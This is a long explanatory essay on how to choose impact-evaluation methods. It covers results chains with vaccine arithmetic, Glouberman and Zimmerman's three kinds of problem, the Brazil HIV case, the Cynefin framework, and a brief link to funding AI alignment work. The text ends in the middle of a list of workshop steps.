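# Simple, complicated and complex problems: choosing how to evaluate impact, with applications to AI alignment work

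## Results chains and what they assume

Impact evaluation compares what happened under a programme with what would have happened without it. Governments, aid agencies and foundations pay for these studies partly to improve later programmes and partly to account for the money. Evaluators often start with a diagram of boxes connected in a row by arrows, with funds and staff at the left and some benefit to society at the right. Such a diagram describes some programmes fairly accurately but leaves out most of what determines whether others succeed. Evaluators have used the distinction between simple, complicated and complex problems, which Glouberman and Zimmerman published in 2002, to tell these programmes apart.

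Evaluators have to estimate the counterfactual, the situation without the programme, because nobody can observe it. The OECD/IsDB *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard reference in development aid, lists three ways to do this: a control group that does not receive the programme, some other comparison group, or a hypothetical reconstruction. Comparing participants with their own past is cheaper but can be badly misleading. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes a firm that recruits patients who had a heart attack or similar event in the previous year and counts the fall in their medical costs as a saving. Those costs would have dropped anyway, because the emergency and the surgery were over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because people picked at an extreme moment tend to look more ordinary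 later.

A control group guards against that error. In 2020 Finkelstein and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a programme in Camden, New Jersey, that gave intensive help after discharge to adults with at least two hospital stays in six months. According to the review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, 95% of the patients engaged with the programme, yet it had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. The review adds that the planned home visit and doctor's appointment took place less than 30% of the time. Readmission counts alone cannot show whether the programme was badly designed or failed because too few of these visits took place.

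An evaluator needs a programme theory, also called a theory of change, to separate those explanations. This is an explicit account of how the designers expect the programme to cause its results, and under what conditions. *Role of theory in impact evaluation*, a guide from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), advises writing the theory before the programme starts and revising it as evidence comes in. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, asks for the assumption behind each causal step and the strength of the evidence for it. The simplest way to draw a programme theory is a results chain, or linear logic model, which is a one-way sequence from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes and impact.

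### The five boxes and a worked example

Much of the current practice goes back to the *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), which the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, an American charity, wrote for the organisations it funds. Patricia Rogers, an evaluation researcher in Melbourne, singles out the guide's diagram as particularly influential. Readers follow its boxes from left to right as a series of "if … then" statements. If the programme has certain resources, its staff can carry out the planned activities; if they do, they will deliver the intended products or services; if they deliver these, participants will benefit; and if participants benefit, organisations, communities or systems may change. The foundation expects short-term outcomes within one to three years and impact in about seven to ten, often after its grant has ended.

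In a hypothetical results chain, a health service buys 10,000 doses of a vaccine. Nurses administer 90% of them, one per person. The vaccine fully protects 80% of the people who receive it and does not protect the rest. An unprotected person has a 5% chance of catching the disease that year.

| Box | Meaning in the Kellogg guide | Vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Human, financial, organisational and community resources | Money, nurses, 10,000 doses |
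| Activities | What the programme does with the resources | Running clinics |
| Outputs | Direct products of the activities | 9,000 people vaccinated |
| Outcomes | Changes in participants' behaviour, knowledge, skills, status or functioning | 7,200 people protected |
| Impact | Change in organisations, communities or systems | 360 fewer cases of disease |

The whole evaluation is one multiplication: 10,000 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 360 cases averted. The last factor is the counterfactual, the share of the 7,200 protected people who would have caught the disease if the clinics had never opened. An observer at the clinics could count the doses and the injections, but the 80% has to come from trials of the vaccine and the 5% from an estimate of how many cases there would have been that year without the programme.

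The multiplication is valid only under certain conditions. The rates have to stay fixed, so that people accept the last thousand doses as readily as the first thousand. In practice the 90% might fall to 60% once the nurses have reached everyone who lives near a clinic. The programme has to work along one causal path, from dose to immunity to fewer cases. If the nurses also hand out soap, or if people who feel safe stop boiling their water, the calculation misses the effect on cases. Finally, results have to be proportional to effort, so that half the doses avert 180 cases and twice the doses avert 720.

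A results chain also assumes that somebody named the outcomes in advance and that the setting stays stable. The planners here chose to count cases of one disease, so if the clinics turn out to be most useful for finding untreated tuberculosis, the chain has no box for that. A stable setting means no new strain of the disease and no sudden arrival of refugees. *Using Programme Theory to Evaluate Complicated and Complex Aspects of Interventions* (Rogers, 2008) cites Barnes and colleagues, who evaluated partnerships against health inequality in England and observed that such models assume an environment calm enough for managers to notice a failure and correct it on the evidence. Rogers's own description of the simple case adds a single organisation in charge and a mechanism that works the same way everywhere.

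### When vaccinated people protect others

Real vaccines violate the proportionality condition more plainly than the others. A person who does not catch an infection does not pass it on, so vaccination also lowers the risk for unvaccinated neighbours, an effect epidemiologists call herd protection.

A cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, assigned individuals at random to vaccine or placebo, but chance and uneven participation left some neighbourhoods with many more vaccinated people than others. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* reports a reanalysis of 6,423 clusters of related households. Among people who had received only the placebo, 7 in 1,000 caught cholera where coverage was lowest and 1.5 in 1,000 where it was highest. Neighbourhoods with high participation may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the trial's own comparison of vaccine with placebo,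 but the gap is nearly fivefold. *Licensed and Recommended Inactivated Oral Cholera Vaccines* describes a transmission model that used information from the same trial. In the model, vaccinating about half the population reduced cases by 89% among the unvaccinated and by 93% overall. A calculation that held infection risk fixed would show no reduction among the unvaccinated and a reduction of no more than half overall. Longini, Nizam and colleagues (2007) remarked in *Controlling Endemic Cholera with Oral Vaccines* that the evidence of herd protection suggested the potential of these vaccines had been underestimated.

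The worked example can include the same effect. Suppose the clinics serve a town of 20,000, and an unprotected person's risk is proportional to the share of the town that can still catch the disease. This is the simplest rule that lets the risk change; real epidemics follow more intricate curves. With no vaccine, 1,000 people fall ill. The first 10,000 doses protect 7,200 people, or 36% of the town, and the risk for the remaining 12,800 drops from 5% to 3.2%. About 410 of them fall ill, so the programme averts about 590 cases, compared with 360 if the risk were fixed. Another 10,000 doses raise the number of protected people to 14,400 and lower the risk for everyone else to 1.4%, so about 78 people fall ill. The second batch costs as much as the first but averts only about 330 more cases. If *p* is the protected share of the town, the number of cases averted is 1,000*p* with a fixed risk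 and 1,000(2*p* − *p*²) under the new rule.

The number of cases averted now depends on where the doses go. The 20,000 doses avert about 920 cases if the health service sends them all to one such town, and about 1,180 if it divides them between two. The results chain gives 720 either way. *Quantifying the direct and indirect impact of COVID-19 vaccination* (2025) found this pattern in Victoria, Australia, where coverage differed between local government areas. It estimated that spreading the same number of doses equally would have averted about 18,000 more infections, because an extra dose prevents more infections where coverage is low.

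The returns nearly vanish at the far end of the curve. Vaccinating pregnant women against whooping cough protects newborns who are too young for their own vaccine. *Evaluating the cost-effectiveness of maternal pertussis immunization in low- and middle-income countries* reports a model in which this may be a reasonable investment while infant coverage is below the level needed to eliminate the disease, thought to be 90 to 95%. At or above that level, the modelled cost is $1.3 million per year of healthy life saved, because so little whooping cough still circulates. The number of cases averted per dose therefore depends on the population and the time, and an evaluator who applies a figure from one place to another may overestimate or underestimate the vaccine's effect.

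### Managing by the chain

Organisations also use results chains to set targets and judge staff, and then the assumptions matter more. In 2003 the American evaluation scholar Joseph Wholey set out when this kind of management is suitable. According to Rogers, his conditions are that people can agree on the goals and quantify them precisely, that they can measure progress reliably, and that staff activities and their results are both easy to observe. The Postal Service meets these conditions because a manager can watch the sorting and count the letters that arrive. Rogers says that many guides to logic models take their examples from agencies like this and pass over harder cases. The Kellogg guide's introductory example is a family's flight for the December holidays. It meets Wholey's conditions except in its final impact, "continued good family relations", which is hard to quantify precisely.

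Using a chain where it does not fit can overstate the programme's contribution. The boxes leave out the local context, other programmes running at the same time and the characteristics of the people served, so the programme gets credit for the effects of those factors. Suppose the water board repaired the town's wells in the year of the vaccination campaign, reducing the risk without a vaccine to 2%. In the fixed-risk calculation, the clinics then averted 144 cases. An evaluator who uses last year's 5% will report 360, crediting the clinics with cases that the well repairs prevented. The omission also misleads anyone who tries to copy the programme, because the report does not mention the wells.

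This danger grows from left to right along the chain. *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, from the Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG), which brings together the evaluation offices of development banks, explains why. Close to the outputs, the counterfactual is nearly the same as the situation before the project, so a before-and-after comparison gives the right answer. Nobody in the town would have had the vaccine without the clinics. Further along, more outside influences affect the results, and the counterfactual becomes harder to establish. Figures for early results are therefore usually easier to defend than figures for the later results the funder cares about.

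The other main risk Rogers reports is goal displacement, where people meet the original targets even though doing so undercuts the programme's actual goals. Suppose the health service rewards its nurses for vaccinating 9,000 people. The quickest way is to hold clinics in the prosperous districts near the centre, which have piped water and a 1% risk of infection. If the nurses do this, they meet the target exactly and their records are accurate, but the programme averts 72 cases instead of 360. Gregory, a critic whom Rogers quotes, goes further and argues that treating every public task as production can encourage conduct that is accountable but "less responsible, even corrupt".

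Rogers would still use the simple chain for parts of a programme that are tightly controlled, well understood and homogeneous, and for readers who want only a general idea of the causal intent and know that the picture is simplified. Vaccine researchers have reached a similar view of their fixed-risk models. *Comparison of static and dynamic models of maternal immunization*, which applied both kinds of model to whooping cough in Brazil, found that a fixed risk can mislead when large groups of the population are already vaccinated, but may be sufficient over a short period, such as the course of an epidemic.

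Funders of AI safety work face the same choice of tools. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Field-building increases the number, skill, funding or influence of people in a research field instead of doing the research itself. Funders want to compare the impact of all three because the money often comes from one budget. Each kind of work produces things that are easy to count, such as papers, test questions and graduates, which makes it tempting to draw a results chain. The vaccine researchers could tell when their simple model was adequate because they had a better one to check it against, but funders of alignment research seldom do. Evaluators therefore need another way to tell in advance whether a chain is good enough.

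## Glouberman and Zimmerman's three kinds of problem

The distinction between simple, complicated and complex problems comes from *Complicated and Complex Systems* (Glouberman and Zimmerman, 2002), a paper written for the Commission on the Future of Health Care in Canada. Canadians had been proud of Medicare, their public health insurance, but a decade of restructuring wore down their confidence, and in 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) ranked the country's health system 30th in the world. Glouberman and Zimmerman argued that reformers had made matters worse by treating a complex problem as a complicated one. Their examples of the three kinds of problem were following a recipe (simple), sending a rocket to the moon (complicated) and raising a child (complex).

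| | Recipe (simple) | Moon rocket (complicated) | Child (complex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of formulae | Essential | Necessary, but often not sufficient | Limited |
| Does one success assure the next? | Yes, because cooks have tested the recipe | Each success adds assurance | No, it only gives experience |
| Role of expertise | Helpful but not required | Essential, in several fields | Helpful, but neither necessary nor sufficient |
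| Uniformity of cases | Standard product | Rockets are alike in critical ways | Every child is unique |
| Certainty of outcome | Good results every time from the best recipes | High | Uncertainty remains |

A cook who follows a good recipe does not need to understand why it works. Building a rocket also depends on formulae, but it takes specialists in many fields and managers who can coordinate them. Parents can follow a feeding schedule or a vaccination calendar, but no formula covers all of raising a child.

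The tasks differ most in how much one success helps with the next attempt. A successful launch makes the next one safer because the engineers can build nearly the same rocket, and the moon has not changed in response to the first. Children respond to how they are raised and to the people around them. Parents who raised a cautious first child with few rules may find that the same rules fail with a reckless second child, who is also influenced by an older sibling. Expertise also counts for less in raising a child. Many people with no training do it well, and child psychologists sometimes struggle with their own children. The original table has one more row, which lists all three tasks as ones that people can approach with optimism.

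Complex problems contain simple and complicated ones. Raising a child includes measuring a dose of cough syrup, which is simple, and perhaps an operation on a heart defect, which is complicated. Parents could get every such task right and still fail, because the child's temperament, friends and school affect one another and keep changing. Glouberman and Zimmerman list what remains after planners have dealt with the separate parts: unique local conditions, parts that depend on each other, results out of proportion to effort, and a capacity to adapt. In *Complicated And Complex Systems* (Zimmerman, Rykert and Lipmanowicz, 2002), a conversation later that year, Zimmerman calls the step from complicated to complex "a qualitative shift". Adding more experts is not enough to deal with it, and she jokes that children raised by a coordinated team of experts would keep the therapy industry in business.

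Glouberman and Zimmerman draw a similar distinction between acute and chronic disease, which they take from the Stanford physician Halsted Holman. Doctors can often identify every cause of an acute disease and cure it. A chronic disease has no cure and several causes that change over time, so doctor and patient have to learn from each other how to manage it.

### The emergency-room loop

Glouberman and Zimmerman contrast complicated and complex systems in four clusters of characteristics: theory, causality, evidence and planning. Under theory, a complicated system is linear, meaning that effects are proportional to causes, and the person repairing it stands outside it. A complex system is non-linear, and anyone who intervenes becomes part of it. Under causality, the designers of a complicated system get the outcomes they intended. In a complex system, causes run in both directions, and some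 outcomes are emergent, meaning that they arise from interactions during the work and nobody could have specified them in advance. Under evidence, people study complicated systems through averages and best practice, and complex systems through outliers, history and how people actually work together. Under planning, managers of a complicated system decide at a set moment and assume that a big problem needs a big change. In a complex system, decisions take shape gradually and a small change can have a large effect.

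Ontario's hospital planners treated restructuring as a complicated problem. Their restructuring commission used a nine-step method that began with net expenses, then covered savings from efficiency and site closures, and ended with the cost of the new system. The planners carried each figure forward, so an early error affected every later figure. No step covered how patients and staff would react.

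Emergency rooms show why reactions matter. When they become overcrowded, governments give them more money, taken from less urgent services such as social support. People who lose that support get sicker and end up in the emergency room, which then needs even more money. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect acts back on its own cause.

In a hypothetical region with a fixed health budget, the loop could double the cost of extra emergency patients. The patients cost $2 million at first, which managers take from home care. Each dollar they cut creates *k* dollars of new emergency costs. If *k* is 0.5, the cut creates another $1 million of emergency costs. Managers take that from home care too, which creates another $500,000, and so on. The total is $2 million/(1 − *k*), or $4 million, but a planner using a one-way results chain would have budgeted only $2 million. If *k* is 1 or more,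 the costs keep growing until the budget runs out.

The circle also runs in reverse. If the region instead gets $2 million of new money for home care, emergency costs fall by $1 million. Managers can move that saving to home care, and emergency costs eventually fall by $2 million in total. Glouberman and Zimmerman recommend small interventions of this kind and cite telephone advice from nurses, which was already changing who went to emergency rooms.

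Glouberman and Zimmerman don't estimate *k*, although their argument depends on it. If *k* were 0.05, the loop would add only about 5% to the cost, and planners could ignore it. If *k* is stable, the problem is only complicated, because an analyst could measure *k* and budget for it. It becomes complex when people adapt. For example, if family doctors notice that the money has gone to emergency rooms and start sending their patients there, last year's *k* no longer applies.

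### France and Brazil

The paper's evidence is mainly two national cases. France came first in the WHO ranking while spending the same share of its economy on health as Canada, about 9.4%. Between 1990 and 1998 its infant deaths fell from 7.3 to 4.6 per 1,000 births, while Canada's fell from 6.8 to 5.3. Glouberman and Zimmerman conclude that France did better partly because it avoided drastic restructuring and made smaller changes within a stable system, such as its popular support programmes for mothers and young children. They admit that causes are difficult to assign. The ranking is also less reliable than it looks, because the WHO put France sixth and Canada seventh for overall attainment of its goals. The countries differ widely on the WHO's two performance measures, where France came first and fourth and Canada 30th and 35th.

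Brazil's response to AIDS is the more striking case. The World Bank had predicted 1.2 million cases of HIV/AIDS in Brazil by 2000, but Glouberman and Zimmerman put the actual number at about 0.5 million. In the conventional view they describe, a poor country could not afford treatment, illiterate patients could not follow the pill schedule, and the health system was too uneven to deliver the drugs. Governments that accepted this view spent their money on prevention and left most infected people untreated.

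Brazil gave patients the drugs for free. It began producing generic versions in 1994 and by 2000 was making 8 of the 12 drugs it needed. Treatment cost at most $4,200 per patient per year, at least 65% less than the $12,000 it cost in the US, and by some estimates the saving could reach 90%. More than 600 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) helped to reach the poor. Nurses drew a sun or a moon on the labels to show when to take each pill, and churches and charities helped the poorest patients get food to take with the pills. In São Paulo, 70% of patients reached 80% adherence, the same as in San Diego.

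The paper traces these results to different questions:

| Questions that assume a complicated problem | Questions that assume a complex problem |
|---|---|
| Whom can we afford to treat? | How can we cut costs enough to treat everyone who needs it? |
| What would it cost to make sure that illiterate patients take their pills? | How can we explain the pills to a patient who is homeless or cannot read? |
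| Should we concentrate on prevention or treatment? | How can we meet our prevention goals while treating everyone already infected? |
| What infrastructure do we need, and which services must we cut to pay for it? | Which networks already exist, and how can we strengthen them? |

A planner who asks the questions on the left takes the price of drugs, the abilities of patients and the capacity of clinics as fixed, and chooses among the options they allow. A planner who asks the questions on the right treats these limits as things the programme can change, and can also take account of a helpful feedback loop. If people know they can get treatment, more of them come for a test, and staff can teach them about prevention while they are there.

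Yet an engineer facing a purely complicated problem would also ask how to cut costs, and copying a drug takes experts in chemistry and patent law. Much of the difference lies in what Brazil was determined to achieve. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the question about cutting costs, which presupposes a decision to treat everyone.

### Testing the Brazilian case

Glouberman and Zimmerman chose Brazil after it had succeeded. Governments that asked the same hopeful questions and failed would not appear in their paper, so we can't tell from this case how often the approach works. The case also has no comparison group. The only benchmarks are South Africa, which differed from Brazil in many other ways, and the World Bank's forecast.

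The forecast is a poor counterfactual. Sources disagree about its date. *Infectology Society points out ''errors'' in Aids projections* (2004), from Brazil's public broadcaster EBC, puts it in the 1980s, the Population Reference Bureau in the early 1990s, and the International Reporting Project's *Pragmatism Helps Slow AIDS* in 1994. Forecasts at the time could also be very wrong. UNAIDS's *Report on the global HIV/AIDS epidemic* (2000) says that estimates from 1991 for sub-Saharan Africa were three times too low. A forecast for Brazil that was twice too high may therefore reflect ordinary error. The success looks much smaller against the Pan American Health Organization's 1992 estimate for Brazil, which was 750,000.

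Some of the paper's figures need correction. It gives South Africa's infection rate as 25% "of the population", and Zimmerman repeated the figure that October. UNAIDS reported that 19.9% of adults aged 15 to 49 were infected, and that 4.2 million people were infected in all, roughly a tenth of the population. For Brazil, the World Bank's *Brasil Primeiro e Segundo Projetos de Controle de AIDS e DST* (2004), an assessment by the Bank's independent evaluation department, gives 0.65% of adults and about 597,000 infections in 2000, somewhat more than the paper's half a million. Even with these corrections, South Africa's adult rate was about 30 times Brazil's.

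The contrast between Brazil and the Bank is harder to defend. Glouberman and Zimmerman call the "complicated" questions hypothetical and write that Brazil recognised the complexity only implicitly, so they supplied both points of view themselves. The Bank also helped fund the programme, lending Brazil $160 million in 1993 and $165 million in 1998, according to the World Bank evaluators. The first loan covered about a third of non-drug public spending on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. The loans also paid for the work of 181 NGOs under the first project and 795 under the second, so the networks that the paper presents as a hidden local resource depended partly on the Bank's money. *Braiding Public Health and Human Rights* (Cueto and Lopes, 2022) also describes activists, officials and the Bank cooperating after 1992. The paper is right that the Bank had doubts about free treatment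 for everyone. Its second loan excluded antiretroviral drugs because of concern about whether Brazil could keep paying for them.

Nobody knows whether the programme reduced infections. The World Bank evaluators rated both projects satisfactory overall but judged it impossible to assess their effect on new infections, because nobody had collected adequate baseline data or tracked trends. The number of people living with HIV is a poor substitute measure, since effective treatment raises it by keeping patients alive. Mauro Schechter, a Brazilian AIDS researcher quoted by PRB, says the programme "conclusively" showed how linking prevention and treatment can curb an epidemic, but the missing data leave that claim unsupported.

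Chris Beyrer, an epidemiologist who worked on the evaluation, offers a rival explanation. He argues in *Brazil*, published by the American sex-education group SIECUS, that the country had controlled the spread before treatment became available. The dates fit this view. São Paulo set up the first state AIDS programme in 1983, and 11 states had one by 1985, whereas free combination therapy began in 1996. In 2000 most infected Brazilians still did not know they had the virus, so treatment can have brought prevention advice to only a minority of them.

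The evidence on treatment is much better. Average survival after an AIDS diagnosis rose from 5 months in 1989 to 58 months in 1997, and hospital admissions per patient fell from 1.7 a year in 1996 to 0.28 in 2001. The World Bank evaluators note that the same pattern occurred in rich countries once the drugs became widely available.

Brazil's response to HIV kept its good reputation. Brown University (2009) reported that the country had confined HIV to 0.5% of its population and quoted researchers who credited it with changing global drug policy. A later project with similar aims supported the AIDS programme within the national health service, but the World Bank's completion report, *Brazil* (2016), rated its outcomes unsatisfactory and advised heavy investment in local capacity whenever a government decentralises.

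### The repeatability test

Brazil is weak evidence that thinking in terms of complexity produces better policy, but the three categories do not depend on that claim. An evaluator can use them if at least one row of the original table works as a test. Most rows are hard to apply, because every case is unique in some respect, expertise helps with almost everything, and nobody knows how certain an outcome is before the work begins. The most usable row concerns the next attempt, and it suggests a repeatability test: if a programme succeeds once, can a competent team expect to succeed with it in the next case?

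A problem is simple if anyone who follows the written procedure can expect to succeed. It is complicated if only teams with the right expertise and coordination can expect to repeat an earlier success. It is complex if even an experienced team of experts cannot count on succeeding.

The two parts of Brazil's programme differ on this test. Given trained staff and laboratories, antiretroviral drugs worked in Brazil much as they had in richer countries. The campaign to prevent infections depended on local activists, the particular groups at risk and the politics of the time, and nobody has shown that another country could copy it with the same result. The unsatisfactory outcomes of the later AIDS project suggest that even Brazil could not count on repeating its success, although a single disappointment might also reflect poor management.

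The test also shows that the paper puts too much emphasis on non-linearity, because a non-linear problem can be complicated rather than complex. Cholera vaccination, for example, gives results out of proportion to effort, but researchers can model the herd protection and predict it for the next town. A problem is complex when the relationships between causes and effects change from case to case, often because people respond to what the programme does.

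With only a few cases, luck can make the test misleading. A method that works half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. Early failures can mislead too. A new rocket may explode on its first launches, but once engineers find and correct the fault, the correction also works on the next rocket. Evaluators should therefore check whether lessons carry over to the next case, as well as whether successes do. They also have to decide what counts as the next case, since a programme may transfer easily to a neighbouring clinic but fail in another country.

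## The Cynefin framework and how groups use it

The repeatability test works best when somebody has already tried the programme, but managers often have to act before there is any record. Dave Snowden began developing the Cynefin framework at IBM in the late 1990s, at first to manage the company's knowledge and later to help groups make such decisions. It sorts situations by how causes relate to effects and pairs each kind with a way to act. *Cynefin* (kuh-NEV-in) is a Welsh word for habitat. Snowden uses it for the many places, cultures and groups that people belong to, which influence them in ways they don't fully notice.

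Kurtz and Snowden gave the first detailed account of the Cynefin framework in *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003). Snowden and Boone (2025) offer a shorter version for executives in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, which first appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007.

### Three assumptions about organisations

Kurtz and Snowden challenge three assumptions that they see throughout management. The assumption of order is that stable links between cause and effect underlie markets and human behaviour, so enough research will find them and past success will show the best practice for the future. The assumption of rational choice is that people weigh pain against pleasure, so incentives and information will steer them. The assumption of intentional capability is that other people act on purpose. Managers who make this assumption treat a rival's accident as a strategy, even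 though they know how much of their own company's behaviour is accidental.

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy received two Soviet letters in quick succession, one conciliatory and one hard-line, and couldn't make sense of them as coming from one person. According to Kurtz and Snowden, linguists worked out that one came from Khrushchev and the other from the Politburo, and Kennedy could then respond.

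Each assumption holds in some settings. An evaluator who draws a results chain assumes order. Kurtz and Snowden call the alternative "un-order" (as in "undead"), meaning a kind of order that nobody designed and that arises from many interactions. Programmers can simulate flocking birds with three simple rules and no leader. People are harder to simulate because they switch between roles, break rules and react to events far away.

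Kurtz and Snowden illustrate un-order with a story for which they give no source. A group of West Point graduates had to manage playtime at a kindergarten. They set objectives, prepared backup plans and tried to organise the children's play, but the result was chaos. Experienced teachers instead let the children play freely at first, then encourage the games that they, as teachers, like and break up the ones they don't. The best teachers also arrange the room so that good games are more likely to start.

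Kurtz and Snowden see planned and unplanned order as occurring together, so they don't conclude that everything is complex. Most large cities mix planned streets with streets that nobody planned, and most organisations mix formal command with informal trust. Analysts separate the two kinds of order only to understand each one better.

### The five domains

The framework has two ordered domains, two un-ordered ones, and a fifth for situations where people can't tell which of the others applies.

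| Domain (earlier names) | Cause and effect | How to proceed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (known, simple, obvious) | Stable, and evident to any reasonable person | Sense, categorise, respond | A borrower pays too little, and a clerk follows the terms of the loan |
| Complicated (knowable) | Stable, but finding it takes analysis or expertise | Sense, analyse, respond | An engine knocks, and a mechanic diagnoses the fault |
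| Complex | Visible only afterwards, and may not repeat | Probe, sense, respond | A new video site finds out what its users want to do with it |
| Chaotic | No link that anyone can perceive | Act, sense, respond | The immediate aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Confused (disorder) | People disagree about which domain applies | Break the situation into parts and sort each part | Two groups dispute whether the internet's effect on globalisation is complicated or complex |

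A situation in the clear domain can still puzzle a newcomer, because the test is whether the organisation or society knows the answer. For example, an employee who has never read the company's policy on travel to Iceland can look it up.

A complicated situation becomes clear if someone spends enough time and money on research. Usually nobody can, so decision-makers have to trust experts. Kurtz and Snowden think habits of thought are most dangerous in complicated situations, because a small error in one assumption can produce a false conclusion that is hard to trace. Snowden and Boone add that experts tend to dismiss ideas from outsiders. One shoe manufacturer invited its entire staff to suggest designs, and a security guard's design became one of its bestsellers.

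For complex situations, Snowden and Boone recommend starting with probes, which are small experiments that can fail without seriously harming the organisation. Managers watch for patterns, support the useful ones and discourage the rest. YouTube's founders, for example, could not have listed all the uses of their site in advance. When people began to express political views on it, the company sponsored a debate between presidential candidates. Snowden stresses that probes should run in parallel in *Cynefin St David's 2021 (1 of 3)* (2021), an update from the Cynefin Company, which he founded.

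Managers have no time for probes in a chaotic situation, so they have to restore some stability first and then see what worked. Snowden and Boone praise the orders Rudy Giuliani gave as mayor of New York after the September 11 attacks, but they note that the same top-down style drew wide criticism in his ordinary work as mayor. Leaders who succeed in a crisis may find it hard to change their style when it ends.

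One event can involve several domains. In 1993, seven people were murdered at a restaurant in Palatine, a suburb of Chicago. According to Snowden and Boone, Deputy Police Chief Walter Gasior had to calm the first panic (chaotic), keep his department running (clear), call in experts (complicated) and restore the town's confidence over the following weeks (complex). For the last of these, he set up a forum where parents, teachers, students and business owners could share their fears and hear the facts. Snowden and Boone think that sending experts to announce that the town was safe would have risked losing its trust. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the town would have reacted.

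### Why success looks inevitable afterwards

Kurtz and Snowden call the main feature of the complex domain retrospective coherence. Once a pattern has settled, people can trace the path that led to it, and the path looks logical. But they could not have predicted the pattern, because many others might have settled instead and would have looked just as logical.

A hypothetical town shows how this can happen. Two identical cafés open with one regular customer each. Each newcomer picks an existing regular at random, follows that person to their café and becomes a regular there too. After 98 newcomers, the cafés have 100 regulars between them, and every split from 99–1 to 1–99 is equally likely. About half the time, one café has at least three quarters of the customers, and its share seldom moves far after that.

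A consultant who interviews the owners will find reasons for the winner's success. For example, a popular teacher may have come in the first week, and her friends followed. The account may be accurate, but it won't help an investor who wants to open the same two cafés in the next town, because a copy of the winner is no more likely to succeed there than a copy of the loser. Case studies of successful programmes, including Glouberman and Zimmerman's study of Brazil, are open to the same error.

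The café example is more predictable than the situations Kurtz and Snowden have in mind. Its copying rule never changes, so an analyst who watched a hundred such towns could learn how likely each outcome is. In the complex domain, a pattern can repeat for years and then stop. Kurtz and Snowden argue that nobody can inspect the sources of such a pattern, and that observing it may disrupt it.

They don't explain how to distinguish such a pattern from one with a stable cause that nobody has found yet. Snowden and Boone's rule of thumb is that a situation is probably complex if the right answer is elusive and the decision has to rest on incomplete data. But their examples of complicated work include searching for oil, where experts always decide on incomplete data. Analysts may fail to predict a result simply because they know too little.

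### Movement between domains

Situations also move between domains, most dangerously when they fall from clear into chaotic. An organisation's procedures work, so its staff stop looking for signs that the procedures might fail. When conditions change, people notice only what fits their expectations and keep following the procedures until the system breaks. Kurtz and Snowden think the risk grows the longer conditions stay stable. Snowden and Boone blame complacency after success for the most frequent collapses into chaos, although they give no figures. They advise leaders to give dissenters a way to warn them, anonymously if necessary.

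The vaccination programme from the worked example could fall in this way. If a new strain arrived that the vaccine did not protect against, nurses might still give 9,000 injections a year and meet their target. Managers who watched only that number would learn of the failure only when hospitals reported it.

After a collapse, people often accept harsh rules they would have refused before. Kurtz and Snowden call this imposition. It can bring welcome calm, but the new order may become as rigid as the old one and break in turn. Kurtz and Snowden often prefer to move from chaos to the complex domain first, and later turn whatever works into procedures. For example, in a burning theatre, telling people to come towards the back helps only those who know where the back is. If someone shouts that the exits are under the blinking orange lights, everyone can look for the nearest one.

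Organisations move between the complex and complicated domains more deliberately. Managers can loosen control to let new ideas appear, then turn the ones that last into formal practice. Kurtz and Snowden cite a study of IBM's services division, which had 50 to 60 official knowledge areas and tens of thousands of private ones. The official groups could draw on the private ones as long as they left them undisturbed. Ordinary technical progress takes place between the complicated and clear domains, as researchers work out a problem and others make their answer routine.

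Groups sometimes move into chaos on purpose. Kurtz and Snowden use the term "immunisation" for a brief disruption that shakes people's habits without bringing down the organisation. They describe a war game in which employees try to colonise a fictional planet whose aliens resemble the employees' own company.

Even without a plan, shared habits tend to harden into rules and then into rituals, until neglect or accumulated bias makes them fail. Forgetting has the opposite effect, because when experienced people leave, their successors have to rediscover what they knew. A classification can therefore become outdated, so an evaluator who classified a programme as clear at the start should check again after a change of staff, funding or surroundings.

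### New names and the meaning of chaos

In 2003 the domains were known, knowable, complex, chaos and disorder. Snowden and Boone replaced the first two names with simple and complicated, and Snowden later changed simple to obvious. In the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David's Day 2020 (1 of 5)* (2020), he proposed the current names, which replace "obvious" with "clear" and "disorder" with "confused". Boone had long wanted "clear", and people understood "confused" without an explanation. Snowden also began to call this last, central domain "aporetic" when a group enters it deliberately, using a puzzle or paradox to prompt fresh thinking.

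The Cynefin Company's 2021 update changed the order in which Snowden teaches the framework. He now starts with three kinds of system (ordered, complex and chaotic), which he compares to solid, liquid and gas, and only then divides ordered systems into clear and complicated. This agrees with the 2003 paper, in which the line between order and un-order mattered more than the lines within each.

The word "chaos" has caused more trouble. In the Cynefin Company's *The chaos word* (2024), Snowden admitted that he might have been overconfident in thinking its meaning was clear. His basic definition is a state without effective constraints. Mumbai's traffic may look chaotic to a stranger, but it doesn't meet this definition because drivers adjust to one another and to pedestrians who cross in a straight line.

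Snowden distinguishes an accidental loss of constraints, which never lasts because somebody soon imposes order, from one that organisers create by preventing people from talking to one another. Organisers do this to collect independent judgements, as when visitors to a fair guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. If the guessers hear one another's answers, the average is no longer trustworthy. Snowden says this second kind approximates "deterministic chaos", but mathematicians use that term for apparently random behaviour in a system that follows fixed laws. He kept the name of the domain and expects the debate about it to continue.

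The domains seem settled. Snowden later moved his annual updates to estuarine mapping, another of his frameworks, partly because most of the tensions in Cynefin "had been resolved", according to the Cynefin Company. In 2026 the *Cynefin* article on the framework's wiki still listed five domains, with four transitional zones in the most detailed version. That October, the Cynefin Company's *Making Sense of Complexity* announced a series of field guides for the framework's 27th year.

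### Building the framework in a workshop

Kurtz and Snowden don't hand a group the finished diagram and ask it to fill in the boxes. The group builds its own version in an exercise called contextualisation:

1. Participants collect concrete items about one issue, such as events, decisions, beliefs and anecdotes, and write each on a hexagonal sticky note. People tend to cluster hexagons, whereas they sort square notes into categories.
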